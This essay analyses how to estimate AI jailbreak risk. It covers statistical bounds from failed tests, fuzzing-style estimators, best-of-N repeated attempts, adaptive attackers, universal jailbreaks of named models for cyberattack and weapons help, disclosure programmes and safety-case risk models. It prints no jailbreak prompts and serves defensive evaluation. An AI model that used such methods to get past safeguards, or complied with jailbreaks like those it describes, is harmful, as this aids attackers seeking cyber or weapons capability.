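Automation reduces the effort needed to find new attacks. In February 2026 AISI introduced an automated method that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Such a method replaces some of a specialist's hours with computing time, so an earlier estimate of 7 hours would be out of date even if the developer had kept every safeguard in place.

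Developers can also automate the search. When OpenAI tested GPT-5.6, it used more than 700,000 GPU hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, which would cost more than $700,000 at an assumed $1 an hour. An attacker might need much less effort than OpenAI used. AISI's specialists developed some of their jailbreaks for the same model within hours, though possibly before OpenAI had finished its search.

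Bounty prices can fall for the same reason. Carlini and colleagues reported that an AI model wrote one exploit for a known Linux flaw for under $1,000, whereas in 2022 Google raised some rewards for exploiting public kernel flaws to $71,337. The conditions differed, so the figures don't show exactly how far the cost has fallen. Google's cuts to some Chrome rewards in 2026 may mean that exploits have become cheaper to produce, or only that the company had more reports than it wanted to pay for.

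## What a test that found nothing establishes

A test in which every attack failed puts an upper limit on how common working attacks could be, but it can't show that there are none. The limit depends on how many attacks the testers tried and how they chose them. If they tried none, the test sets no limit. For example, Hu and colleagues rated seven kernel defences effective although no exploit in their collection applied to them.

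### The 3/n limit

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that all n attempts fail is (1 − p)^n. If p is large, a long run of failures is unlikely, so a tester can ask how large p could be before the observed run would have had only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 100 failures the upper limit on the success rate is about 3%, and after 1,000 it is about 0.3%. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

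The 95% means that if the true rate were above 3/n, at least 95% of tests of this size would find at least one success. It is not the probability that the true rate is below 3/n, which would also depend on what the tester had reason to believe before the test.

### Applying the limit to FAR.AI's test

FAR.AI tried 1,000 random combinations of jailbreak components on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and found no universal jailbreak for either. The upper limit on the share of combinations that are universal jailbreaks is therefore about 0.3% for each model. The components can form more than 100 million combinations, so the result is compatible with either none or 300,000 of them being universal jailbreaks.

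That count assumes that every combination was equally likely to be sampled. Timm and colleagues instead divided the sample roughly evenly among 23 core strategies, the components that carry the harmful request, with about 43 combinations for each strategy. They chose the other components independently and at random, leaving out invalid combinations.

The 0.3% limit still holds for the average rate across the 23 strategies, with each strategy counting equally. It holds for the share of all combinations only if the strategies have similar numbers of valid combinations. If one strategy accounted for half of the 100 million, it would have had only about 43 samples. With no successes in those samples, the limit on that strategy's success rate would be about 7%. That allows more than 3 million working combinations, so the figure of 300,000 is a rough guide.

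The limit doesn't apply to the 500 combinations that FAR.AI's expert chose by hand, because they are not a random sample. They are still useful evidence, because the same 500 included 231 universal jailbreaks for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which shows that the test could detect this kind of weakness when a model had one.

The 3/n formula also holds only if testers recognise every success. If they recognise only a share d of the working attacks, the limit rises to 3/(d × n). FAR.AI's automated graders missed 23.6% of successful answers, and a jailbreak counted as universal only if it succeeded on 75% of requests. If the graders' misses were spread evenly, a combination would have to work on about 98% of requests for the graders to record 75%. If the test therefore missed half of the universal jailbreaks it tried, the limit would be 0.6% instead of 0.3%.

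Nobody knows how often the graders would miss a success against the best-defended models. The 23.6% comes entirely from answers by Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers also labelled 100 answers each from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They first marked five GPT-5.5 answers as successes that the graders had missed. In a second review, reviewers who couldn't see the earlier verdicts judged all five to be failures, which left no successful answers from either model on which to check the graders.

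### How software testers estimate what they have missed

Software testers face the same problem with fuzzing, running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether any make it fail. A fuzzing campaign can run for weeks without a crash, and the tester has to decide whether to stop.

Marcel Böhme's *STADS* (2018) proposed applying methods from ecology to fuzzing. A biologist who has caught 1,000 insects wants to know how likely the next one is to belong to a new species. Each fuzzing input is like a captured insect, and each distinct behaviour of the program, such as a path through its code, is like a species.

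The Good-Turing estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, gives the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind:

chance of something new ≈ f₁/n

Here n is the number of observations and f₁ is the number of kinds that have appeared exactly once. Suppose 10,000 random inputs reach 300 different paths, and 20 of those paths are reached only once. The estimated chance that the next input reaches a new path is 20/10,000, or 0.2%, because exactly 20 of the 10,000 inputs took a path that would be new to someone who had seen only the other 9,999.

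If every input that exposes a bug also produces a new behaviour, the chance that the next input exposes a bug is at most the chance that it produces a new behaviour. The Good-Turing estimate of the latter is 0.2% in this example, which is looser than the 0.03% that the 3/n formula gives for 10,000 inputs without a crash. But the Good-Turing estimate also reflects how thorough the search has been. If new paths are still turning up regularly, much of the program remains unexplored, even if nothing has crashed yet.

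Testers who have found some jailbreaks could use the estimate to gauge what they have missed. Suppose 1,000 random attempts produce 18 successes, and 9 of these are the only examples of their kind. About 0.9% of further attempts should then succeed in a way that the testers haven't seen. This calculation requires a rule for when two jailbreaks are of the same kind, and researchers haven't agreed on one. If none of the 1,000 attempts succeeds, the formula gives zero, which shouldn't reassure anyone because 1,000 failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 0.3%.

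Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz later found, in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (2021), that such estimates can substantially understate the risk for "greybox" fuzzers, the most widely used kind. A greybox fuzzer tracks which parts of the code each input reaches, keeps the inputs that reach something new and generates variations on them, so its chance of hitting a particular bug rises during the campaign. Estimators designed for purely random fuzzing don't allow for this rise, and they call the resulting error adaptive bias. An engineer who relied on such estimators might need a campaign orders of magnitude longer to get the risk as low as the estimate suggested. The paper proposes new estimators that allow for the change.

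The same error can affect a jailbreak test. Suppose an attacker makes 1,000 attempts while learning about a model. The first 900 have no chance of success, and the last 100 each have a 1% chance. There is about a 37% chance that all 1,000 fail. If they do, a tester who applies the 3/n formula will report an upper limit of 0.3% on the success rate, although the attacker's next attempt has a 1% chance.

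### Forecasting failures too rare to see in a test

A model that fails once in a million requests will probably pass a test of 1,000 requests, but it may fail many times a day in wide use. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) developed a way to forecast such failures from a test with far fewer requests than the model will receive in use.

Their method uses information that a count of successes throws away. The same prompt can get a refusal many times and a harmful answer once. The researchers call the chance that one answer shows the unwanted behaviour the prompt's elicitation probability. Two prompts that both failed in a test may have elicitation probabilities of one in a hundred and one in a billion. If n prompts have elicitation probabilities p₁ to pₙ and each gets one answer, the chance of at least one failure is:

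aggregate risk = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

The chance that at least one prompt succeeds can be high even when each prompt is unlikely to succeed. If 100,000 prompts each have an independent one in 100,000 chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%.

Testers can't measure every prompt that people will send after release, so Jones and colleagues estimate how the largest elicitation probabilities grow as the number of prompts rises. They convert each probability p into a score:

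score = −ln(−ln p)

If Q(n) is the score that only one prompt in n exceeds, extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record highs and lows, suggests that among the highest scores:

ln(1/n) ≈ a × Q(n) + b

The researchers find a and b by fitting a straight line to the ten highest scores in the test, then extend the line to larger n. On this line, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −ln p by a constant. Suppose the worst prompt in 100 typically has an elicitation probability of 0.01%, and the worst in 1,000 has 0.1%. The constant is then 0.75, and the forecast is about 0.6% for the worst prompt in 10,000 and 2% for the worst in 100,000.

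Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 machine-written prompts for each substance. They used older Claude models and drew on tests of 100 to 1,000 prompts to make forecasts for up to 90,000. In most of these experiments they measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes much less computation than generating and checking thousands of answers. The table compares their method with a simpler one that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

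| Forecast of the worst prompt's elicitation probability | Method based on the highest scores | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, in powers of ten | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |

An average error of 1.7 powers of ten is a factor of about 50. The method was within a factor of ten in 72% of cases, so some of the remaining 28% must have been very far off. This method is still the safer of the two for a developer, because it is less likely to make a model look better than it is.

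The researchers also ran a more realistic test on Claude 3.5 Haiku. They sampled 100 or 500 answers to each prompt and looked for useful instructions. They selected substances for which no prompt in a set of 100 got such instructions more than half the time. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether any prompt in a larger set would do so.

Such forecasts could make a test that found nothing more informative. In the first stage of FAR.AI's test, a combination that worked on three of eight requests was counted as a failure, as was one that worked on none. Running the near misses many more times would help show how far the model was from failing. But Jones and colleagues assume that people will send the same kinds of prompt after release as in the test, and that attackers will not adapt. They also checked their forecasts only up to a thousandfold increase in the number of prompts,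 whereas a popular model handles billions.

### What repeated attempts add

An attacker can also repeat the same request. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k, which approaches 100% as k grows for any p above zero.

Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) measured this growth in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* by sending models many slightly altered copies of each harmful request. With 10,000 copies per request, they got harmful answers to 89% of requests from GPT-4o and 78% from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both now old models. The share of requests that succeeded, written as ASR, followed a regular curve as the number of attempts N increased, with a and b constants for each model:

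−ln(ASR) ≈ a × N^(−b)

Developers can fit this curve to a few hundred attempts and extend it to estimate what a more persistent attacker would achieve.

With repeated attempts, the share of requests that succeed rises more slowly than the formula for a single request suggests. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) traced this to a small share of requests that almost never succeed on one attempt, which hold the average down. Suppose half of the requests succeed 10% of the time and the other half 0.1% of the time. The average is about 5%, and if every request had that rate, more than 92% would succeed within 50 attempts. The actual share is about 52%, because nearly all the easy requests succeed but only about 5% of the hard ones do. The average success rate on one attempt therefore isn't enough to predict how many requests will succeed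 after repeated attempts.

Later forecasts have tried to use more realistic prompts. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the company had GPT-5.6 Sol write new final answers in past conversations between ChatGPT users and GPT-5.5. An automated grader then looked for answers that broke OpenAI's rules. OpenAI forecast about 8.6 harassment violations per 100,000 answers. To check the method, it simulated GPT-5.5 in the same way and compared the result with GPT-5.5's actual behavior. The estimates were typically off by a factor of 1.2, and by more for rarer violations.

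This is far more precise than the forecasts of Jones and colleagues, but it addresses a different question. Most of those conversations came from ordinary users, and all of them took place before anyone could attack the new model. OpenAI also says that changes in how people use ChatGPT can make the forecasts less accurate.

### How an adapting attacker escapes the limit

The 3/n limit depends on three assumptions: the attempts are independent, they come from a fixed population of attacks, and the system stays the same. Someone who adapts to the model can violate all three.

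FAR.AI's attempts were independent because the researchers fixed every combination in advance, so the model's replies didn't affect later attempts. A real attacker can use each refusal to improve the next attempt, just as a greybox fuzzer uses the code that each input reaches to choose later inputs. A long run of failures may therefore help a later attempt succeed.

A sample also puts an upper bound on the success rate only for the population it was drawn from. FAR.AI sampled from every valid combination of 67 components, so its bound doesn't cover jailbreaks that use anything else or adapt to the model's replies. Even within that population, an attacker has no reason to choose at random, and the expert's choices worked far more often than random ones against the two models that were jailbroken.

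The system also usually changes between tests. AISI built a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours, and it worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had supplied, according to The Decoder. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking the final version. FAR.AI later found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 among its 1,500 combinations. The updates may have worked, or FAR.AI's combinations may not have included anything like AISI's jailbreak. To find out, someone would have to run AISI's jailbreak and variants of it on the updated system.

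Each fix also restarts the count. If testers make 900 failed attempts, find a jailbreak, wait for a fix and then make another 100 failed attempts, they have 100 failures against the current system and an upper limit of 3%. They can't add the earlier 900, because those attempts tested a different set of safeguards.

### The universal jailbreak of GPT-5.6 Sol

FAR.AI tested GPT-5.6 Sol in the week of 13 July 2026 and found no universal jailbreak. On 3 August, Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, wrote that the most recent universal jailbreak of a leading model had made GPT-5.6 Sol help with cyberattacks.

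AISI's set of universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity best fits this description, although the match is not certain. OpenAI disclosed them on 9 July, the date of its system card. Some let the model carry out long tasks such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits. If Barton-Cooper and Gleave meant these jailbreaks, AISI found them before FAR.AI's test, and only the mention of them came later.

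The two results are compatible. AISI's testers could read the reasoning of OpenAI's safety monitor and the exact wording of its policies, and they saw immediately how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. FAR.AI, like real attackers, had none of this information, and it sent its combinations through the ordinary paid service. It also tested written answers in a chat, while some of AISI's jailbreaks worked on long tasks in which the model acts as an agent. OpenAI had tried to block AISI's jailbreaks by launch, so they may have stopped working by the time FAR.AI ran its test.

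OpenAI's search for jailbreaks shows how narrow a finding of 0% can be. With the safeguards on, the best universal jailbreak that its automated attackers found let the model complete 10% of the tasks in CyberGym, a test of cybersecurity skills. After OpenAI added mitigations, the figure fell to 0%. If the test had 100 independent tasks, the upper limit on this attack's success rate would be about 3%, and with 1,000 tasks it would be about 0.3%. Either limit applies only to this attack, which OpenAI had already seen when it designed the mitigations. OpenAI thinks that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model.

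### Vassilev's argument that no fixed set of safeguards is enough

Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), argues that for any model and any finite set of safeguards, some prompt will get past them. In June 2026 NIST announced what it described as a mathematical proof of this, in which Vassilev extends Kurt Gödel's 1931 result on the limits of formal systems.

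Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, treats safeguards as a checker that accepts a statement only if it can verify a proof of it. The argument then follows a version of Gödel's theorem by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin:

1. A policy forbids infinitely many prompts, because anyone can make a forbidden prompt longer by adding harmless text.
2. Choose a large number n and consider the statement "every program that outputs prompt x is longer than n". Only finitely many programs have length n or less, and each outputs at most one prompt. The statement must therefore be true for infinitely many forbidden prompts.
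3. Suppose the checker could verify the statement for some prompt. A program could then go through all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs until it found a verified case, and output that prompt.
4. That program is short, because the only part of it that grows with n is the number n itself, which takes about log₂ n bits to write down. For a large enough n, the program is shorter than n.
5. The program has therefore output a prompt that no program this short can output. This is a contradiction, so the checker can't verify the statement for any forbidden prompt.

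Vassilev also gives a version for real models, which accept prompts only up to a maximum length.

The proof shows that no checker can establish every true statement about how long a program must be to output a forbidden prompt. A safeguard instead has to decide whether to block a prompt, which it can do without proving anything about it. The proof itself assumes that a computer can identify forbidden prompts, because the program in step 3 goes through them one by one. A system that refuses every request is a finite safeguard that no prompt defeats, although it is useless. Showing that some prompt will get past any safeguard therefore requires a further argument about systems that must also answer legitimate requests in ordinary language.

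Vassilev offers reasons of that kind. Human language is ambiguous, the same words can express a harmless or a harmful purpose, and attackers have endless ways to disguise a request. These reasons are plausible and consistent with AISI's experience of finding vulnerabilities in every system it has tested, but they are empirical and don't have the certainty of a theorem.

Even if the conclusion is right, we can't infer from it how many prompts get through, how often they work or how hard they are to find. It would hold both for a model with one working jailbreak among 10^100 prompts and for a model that anyone can break in a minute. So it doesn't justify treating all models as equally weak, or dismissing a fix because some attack must remain. It does count against a developer's claim that a model has no jailbreaks, though the 3/n limit already means that testing alone can't establish such a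 claim.

The proof gives attackers no method for finding a working prompt, so Vassilev concludes that defenders can still make the search harder. Vassilev advises developers to keep looking for new attacks, update their safeguards against each one and prepare to limit the damage when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make finding a new exploit take more resources than attackers have. A developer can measure progress towards that aim by recording how much effort each unsuccessful search took, who carried it out and what access they had.

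## Tracking the risk after release and reporting it

After a model is released, far more people attack it than tested it beforehand. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) point out that safeguards can lose effectiveness for this reason alone, because people who mean no harm may find a jailbreak and share it with people who do. Developers therefore have to keep measuring the risk after release, partly with data that tests before release can't provide.

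### What a developer can learn only from use

The simplest of these figures is the number of reported jailbreaks, which depends heavily on how easy reporting is. When Fable 5 returned in July 2026, Anthropic opened a programme for reporting cybersecurity jailbreaks of the model on HackerOne, a website that handles vulnerability reports. It also said it was creating a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock. If reports rose after that, the cause could be the new channel rather than weaker safeguards. A developer with no channel may receive almost no reports even if its safeguards are weak.

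Time to fix needs a stated start and end. Amazon told officials about its Fable 5 finding on 11 June, and Anthropic announced the new classifier 19 days later, on 30 June. But Anthropic shut off the model on 12 June, so the public could use the unfixed version for only about three days after its release. If Anthropic had left the model running while it trained the classifier, the public could have used the unfixed version for about seven times as long, but the time to fix would still have been 19 days.

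Detected misuse is harder to interpret. A classifier's logs record the attempts it blocked, and a rise may mean more attackers or a more sensitive classifier. Successful attacks are the most likely to be missing from the logs. Anthropic keeps traffic on its strongest models for 30 days, so staff who learn of a new technique could look for earlier uses of it, but only within that period. Outside reports show that misuse occurs, but not how often. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members in jailbreaking and that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks.

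The developer also has to know which products have the fix. Anthropic restored Fable 5 to its own four products on 1 July and said access through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services would follow as quickly as possible. A company that fixes a model without taking it offline may run old and new safeguards at the same time, and attackers can then choose a product that still lacks the fix.

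### Whether finding flaws uses them up

Fixing reported jailbreaks makes a model safer in the long run only if the supply of jailbreaks is limited. Software researchers have argued for two decades about whether the supply of vulnerabilities is limited.

In *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004), Eric Rescorla looked for signs that published vulnerabilities were running out. If they were, reports about any one version of a program should have become rarer as it aged. Rescorla used a public database to examine four operating systems, including Windows NT 4.0, with 111 vulnerabilities, and Solaris 2.5.1, with 106. None showed a clear decline. Rescorla then grouped vulnerabilities by the year programmers introduced them, and only those from 1999 showed a clear downward trend.

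Pooling all 1,391 usable vulnerabilities did produce a decline, but Rescorla warned that this exaggerates depletion, because a study covering a few years can't include old flaws in new programs. Even in this favourable case, depletion would be slow. The paper gives the half-life, the time in which people find half of the remaining flaws, as about 2.5 years in one place and about 3.5 in another. The two curves Rescorla fitted imply about 2.3 and 2.8 years, so the lower figure is probably intended.

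Two years later, Ozment and Schechter, in *Milk or Wine*, reached a different conclusion about OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers have long prioritized security. They searched the source code's history to find when each of 140 vulnerabilities was introduced. Of these, 87 were already present in the version released in May 1998, when the study period began. People reported 58 of these old flaws in the first half of the 7.5-year study and 28 in the second half, a statistically significant fall.

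The decline was still slow. Half of the old flaws that were eventually reported survived for at least 2.6 years. Ozment and Schechter tried seven statistical models, and only one fitted acceptably. Its estimate was that 67.6% of the old flaws had been found, which would leave about 42 undiscovered after 7.5 years of work. Ozment's earlier paper, *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, had found a faster decline that started sooner, but Ozment replaced that analysis with the 2006 results after collecting more data.

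The two sides disagree partly because their data differ. Rescorla's database often didn't record when a flaw first appeared, whereas Ozment and Schechter traced each one by hand. Ozment and Schechter also chose OpenBSD because it seemed especially likely to improve, so their result doesn't show that ordinary software does. *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?* (Shi, Zou and colleagues) later extended the OpenBSD record to 22 years and added nine years of the Firefox browser. Both became less vulnerable with time, although newer developers did not necessarily write more secure code.

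None of these studies could measure how hard people were looking for flaws. Reports of flaws in an old version may fall because few remain or because researchers have moved on to something newer. Ozment and Schechter acknowledge this problem, and Rescorla had it too.

The OpenBSD result also depends on most of the code staying the same. At the end of the study, at least 61% of the lines in the latest version dated from the first one, so a flaw that developers had removed usually stayed removed. Anthropic replaced Fable 5's biology classifier about two months after launch. Each retraining can close some gaps and open others, so the supply of jailbreaks may never shrink as OpenBSD's old flaws did. To find out, a developer would have to track old and new jailbreaks separately, as Ozment and Schechter did with flaws.

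### How often two people find the same flaw

If attackers rarely find the same flaws as defenders, fixing a reported flaw takes little away from them. In 2017, researchers at the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, studied this in Ablon and Bogart, in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*. They had access to a stockpile of undisclosed vulnerabilities from 2002 to 2016 and checked how many of them other people had found. CyberScoop reported these results:

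| Time since the start of the interval | Share that others had found |
|---|---|
| 90 days | 0.87% |
| 1 year | 5.7% |
| 14 years | 40% |

On average, a vulnerability lasted 6.9 years before it became public. No single annual rate of discovery fits the table. At a steady 5.7% a year, others would have found about 56% of the vulnerabilities after 14 years, rather than 40%.

In the same year, Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris estimated in *Taking Stock* that a much higher share of vulnerabilities, 15% to 20%, have a second, independent discoverer within a year. They used data on more than 4,300 vulnerabilities. The difference probably comes from what each team counted. A stockpile contains flaws that somebody thought worth keeping secret, and these may be unusually hard to find. Public bug records contain many flaws that several people found by running similar tools on the same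 popular software. The higher range is probably the better guide for a developer that receives reports from the public, while the lower figure may better describe the flaws a well-funded attacker keeps in reserve.

Repeat findings can also help estimate how many flaws remain, much as biologists estimate an animal population by marking and recapturing animals. Suppose two teams search independently, each finds 20 jailbreaks, and 10 appear on both lists. Each team has found half of the other's list, which suggests that it has found about half of all the jailbreaks and that the total is about 40. If only one jailbreak appears on both lists, the estimate is 400. Teams that start from the same public tricks will overlap more than independent ones, which makes the estimate too low.

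Rescorla used rediscovery to question whether researchers should disclose flaws at all. Publishing a flaw with its patch tells attackers about it while many machines remain unpatched. If the researcher stays silent, nobody suffers unless an attacker finds the flaw independently. Disclosure therefore reduces the expected cost of intrusions only if:

chance of rediscovery × (cost of secret attacks + cost of public attacks) > cost of public attacks

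With RAND's 14-year figure of 40%, secret attacks would have to cost more than one and a half times as much as public ones. Rescorla also considered the case in which attackers eventually find every flaw, so disclosure brings the cost forward. At a discount rate of 3% a year, disclosure is then worthwhile only if a flaw that attackers find first costs about 12% more than one that a researcher discloses. Rescorla thought even a 10% difference was unlikely.

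Rescorla noted that the calculation changes if a developer can fix a flaw without publishing it. A company that hosts its own model can do this by changing the classifier for every user at once and keeping the technique confidential. This nearly eliminates the harm from public attacks, so reporting is worthwhile even if rediscovery is rare. The exception is a jailbreak that also works on other companies' models or on downloaded copies, because the first company can't fix those.

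### Where a jailbreak report can go

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and AI Security Institute have proposed two kinds of programme for reporting such weaknesses. Rowe's *Disclosure advice for AI system developers* calls them safeguard bypass bounty programmes, which offer rewards, and safeguard bypass disclosure programmes. The agencies drew on the NCSC's guidance for software vulnerabilities and the institute's experience judging a public contest to attack AI agents.

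They advise developers to define what counts as a success, to look for and address weaknesses themselves before opening a programme, and to make reports easy to track and reproduce, for example with unique identifiers. According to Infosecurity Magazine, they also warn that sorting reports can take a lot of work and that a programme doesn't by itself make a model safer. They leave open how to judge severity without knowing where a model is running, how to handle attacks that work on several companies' models, and how public a programme should be.

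In August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Both run bounties for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Researchers must apply, sign a non-disclosure agreement and accept grading by a rubric they can't see. Anthropic's terms forbid participants from disclosing jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", without its express consent. OpenAI's terms cover all prompts, answers, findings and communications.

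Anthropic's HackerOne programme for cybersecurity is much more open. It pays nothing, but anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing an NDA, publish it after agreeing the timing with Anthropic, and report it to other affected companies. The risks from biology are no smaller, so Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure after the government's action against Fable 5.

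They criticize the NDAs partly on safety grounds. A jailbreak that works on several models may be most dangerous if only one developer hears about it, and the agreements don't clearly allow the finder to tell the others. They accept that publishing too early could help attackers, so they would keep full prompts and harmful answers confidential. But they would let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period, and notify governments and other affected developers at any time.

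Because the NDAs stop researchers from discussing their findings, two researchers can't tell whether they found the same jailbreak, and only the developer can count repeat findings. The NDAs also stop researchers from saying publicly that a fix failed.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave also object that developers grade reports about their own products. A company that advertises how well its model withstood testing has a reason to rate a successful jailbreak as minor. It may also fear that a written record of a known danger would help someone sue it later. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest an independent appeal, with published totals of how often a company's leadership overrules it. Both have a stake in this, because Gleave's organisation tests models for developers and Barton-Cooper has submitted jailbreaks. But the companies' incentive exists regardless, and the argument over Amazon's finding shows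 how far two gradings of the same output can differ.

Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their vulnerability programmes. Google says this is because fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", and it prefers people to use the reporting tools inside its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried these tools. They could mark an answer as unsafe but not describe the technique that produced it, and they received no acknowledgement. They also dispute Google's reason, because some methods block a whole class of jailbreaks after a few examples of it.

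A report can lead to a quick fix for attacks of the same type, as Peng and colleagues found, but making a model resist types of attack that nobody has reported is a long-term problem, as Google suggests. Developers therefore have reason to expect more reports after each fix, but this doesn't justify refusing them.

In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI's safety address about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Without a working reporting channel, nobody outside the company can say whether or when it fixed the problem.

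In the longer term, Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse to receive reports, grade them and notify every affected company. It would also publish how many jailbreaks each model had, how severe they were and how long the fixes took. The CERT Coordination Center has played a similar role for software since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several US universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems into the centre's process, though the tool depends on developers choosing to take part.

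### When a developer loosens a safeguard

Figures about reports and fixes cover changes that tighten safeguards, but a developer may also loosen them. At launch, Fable 5 blocked almost all biology questions and passed them to a weaker model. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) describes users whose harmless requests triggered the classifier, sometimes stopping a session partway through a task. Its August 2026 replacement cut these diversions by about 85% in Anthropic's tests.

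Anthropic published much less about the effect on risk. It had found in its assessments that Fable 5 could give a malicious user significant help, unavailable anywhere else, towards a biological weapon. Anthropic said it had verified that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" on harmful requests and on research with both beneficial and harmful uses. Virology, toxicology and molecular design remain blocked. The announcement doesn't include the share of harmful requests that the old and new classifiers missed, or how either performed against jailbreaks.

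The 85% reduction isn't enough to tell how many harmful requests the new classifier misses. Suppose the old classifier diverted 1,000 requests, 10 of them harmful, and the new one diverts 150, which is 85% fewer. All 10 harmful requests could be among the 150, in which case users benefited greatly with no loss of safety. If only 5 of them are, the new classifier misses half of the harmful requests that the old one caught.

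Jailbreaks could make the added risk larger than tests with plain requests suggest. Anthropic says Fable 5's classifiers block some harmless requests as a safety margin, and that this margin stops many jailbreaks. Narrowing it makes it easier for a disguised request to get through. Anthropic says the new classifier is also better at telling harmless requests from risky ones, which could make up for the narrower margin. Testing both versions with the same jailbreaks would show whether it does.

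### Turning results into a decision

Suppose a developer has measured how long testers need to get past its safeguards. It still has to decide whether that is long enough. AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out five steps:

1. State what the safeguards must prevent, against which attackers and under what assumptions.
2. List the safeguards, including those that restrict access and those that keep the others working over time.
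3. Gather evidence that they work, with outsiders either producing or reviewing it.
4. Plan regular reassessments, since new jailbreaks will appear.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient, and write down why.

The institute recommends sharing the written justification with outside reviewers and sees value in publishing a redacted version. The steps apply to many kinds of threat, but they include no threshold for how many hours of attacker effort are enough.

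Clymer and colleagues, who include researchers from the institute, offer one answer by writing a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In their example, an imaginary developer wants to show that its assistant doesn't raise the expected harm from one kind of misuse above a chosen threshold.

Experts write a set of requests that an attacker would need answered. Paid testers then try to get useful answers, and the developer records how many requests each tester has gotten answered after each hour of work. Banning testers' accounts would interrupt the test, so the developer tells testers when it would have banned them and adds time to their totals. A separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks.

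The developer then estimates how extra work affects real attackers. The model covers novices, whom Clymer and colleagues define as people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. An attempt must last more than two weeks to count. The annual risk is:

risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the expected number of attempts a year, D is the damage from a successful one, p(t) is the chance of success after time t, and f(t) describes how long attackers are willing to work. To find the harm that the assistant adds, the developer calculates the risk with the safeguarded assistant and subtracts the risk with no assistant.

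Safeguards change p(t). If the work would take an attacker three months with an unsafeguarded assistant, and getting past the safeguards takes another three, the attacker needs six months to reach the same chance of success, and some attackers will give up before then.

For example, assume 50 attempts a year. Half the attackers stop after one month and half after six. The safeguards double the time everything takes.

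| Situation | Success after 1 month | Success after 6 months | Expected successes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 0% | 1% | 0.25 |
| Assistant without safeguards | 1% | 10% | 2.75 |
| Assistant with safeguards | 0.4% | 4% | 1.10 |

The assistant adds 2.5 successes a year without safeguards and 0.85 with them. The developer multiplies the number of added successes by the damage from each one to get the added harm, then compares that with its threshold.

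The developer releases the model only if the estimated risk is below the threshold, and keeps testers searching for as long as the model is available. If the estimate is heading above the threshold, the developer acts within a month, for example by improving the safeguards or restricting access. To check whether a month is fast enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated a universal jailbreak that suddenly makes the safeguards useless. With their example settings, the risk took three months to cross the threshold, because novices still had a lot of work to do.

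The method is useful because the developer has to estimate how much an hour of attacker effort reduces risk. It also shows why a seemingly impressive delay may offer little protection. The AI Security Institute's specialists took more than 7 hours to break one well-defended model, but 7 hours barely matter to someone planning to spend six months. The safeguards help much more if novices need far longer than specialists, as the institute expects, or if bans and fixes keep forcing attackers to start again.

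The answer depends on quantities that nobody can measure well, such as how many people will try and when they will give up. Clymer and colleagues describe their model as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters and some false assumptions, though a developer can choose cautious values. The three-month result also assumes that a new jailbreak doesn't attract more attackers, which seems optimistic if the jailbreak is widely known.

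The model also leaves out some of the threats that worry developers most. Anthropic is concerned about state weapons programmes as well as novices, and states can spend more than $30,000. Clymer and colleagues say their argument is hard to make when an attacker can cause serious harm quickly or with a few requests. Some cyberattacks fit this description because a single answer can contain a working exploit. A one-month deadline is therefore easier to justify for biology than for cybersecurity.

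The safety and security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) is a voluntary way for developers of the most capable models to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories should set their own criteria for acceptable risk, with a safety margin, and release a model only if the risk that remains after their safeguards meets those criteria. They must explain the decision in a report to the EU's AI Office, keep the report up to date and notify the office of serious incidents. The public may see only a summary of the report. The code doesn't set a maximum attack success rate or a minimum cost of attack, so two developers can both comply while accepting different levels of risk.

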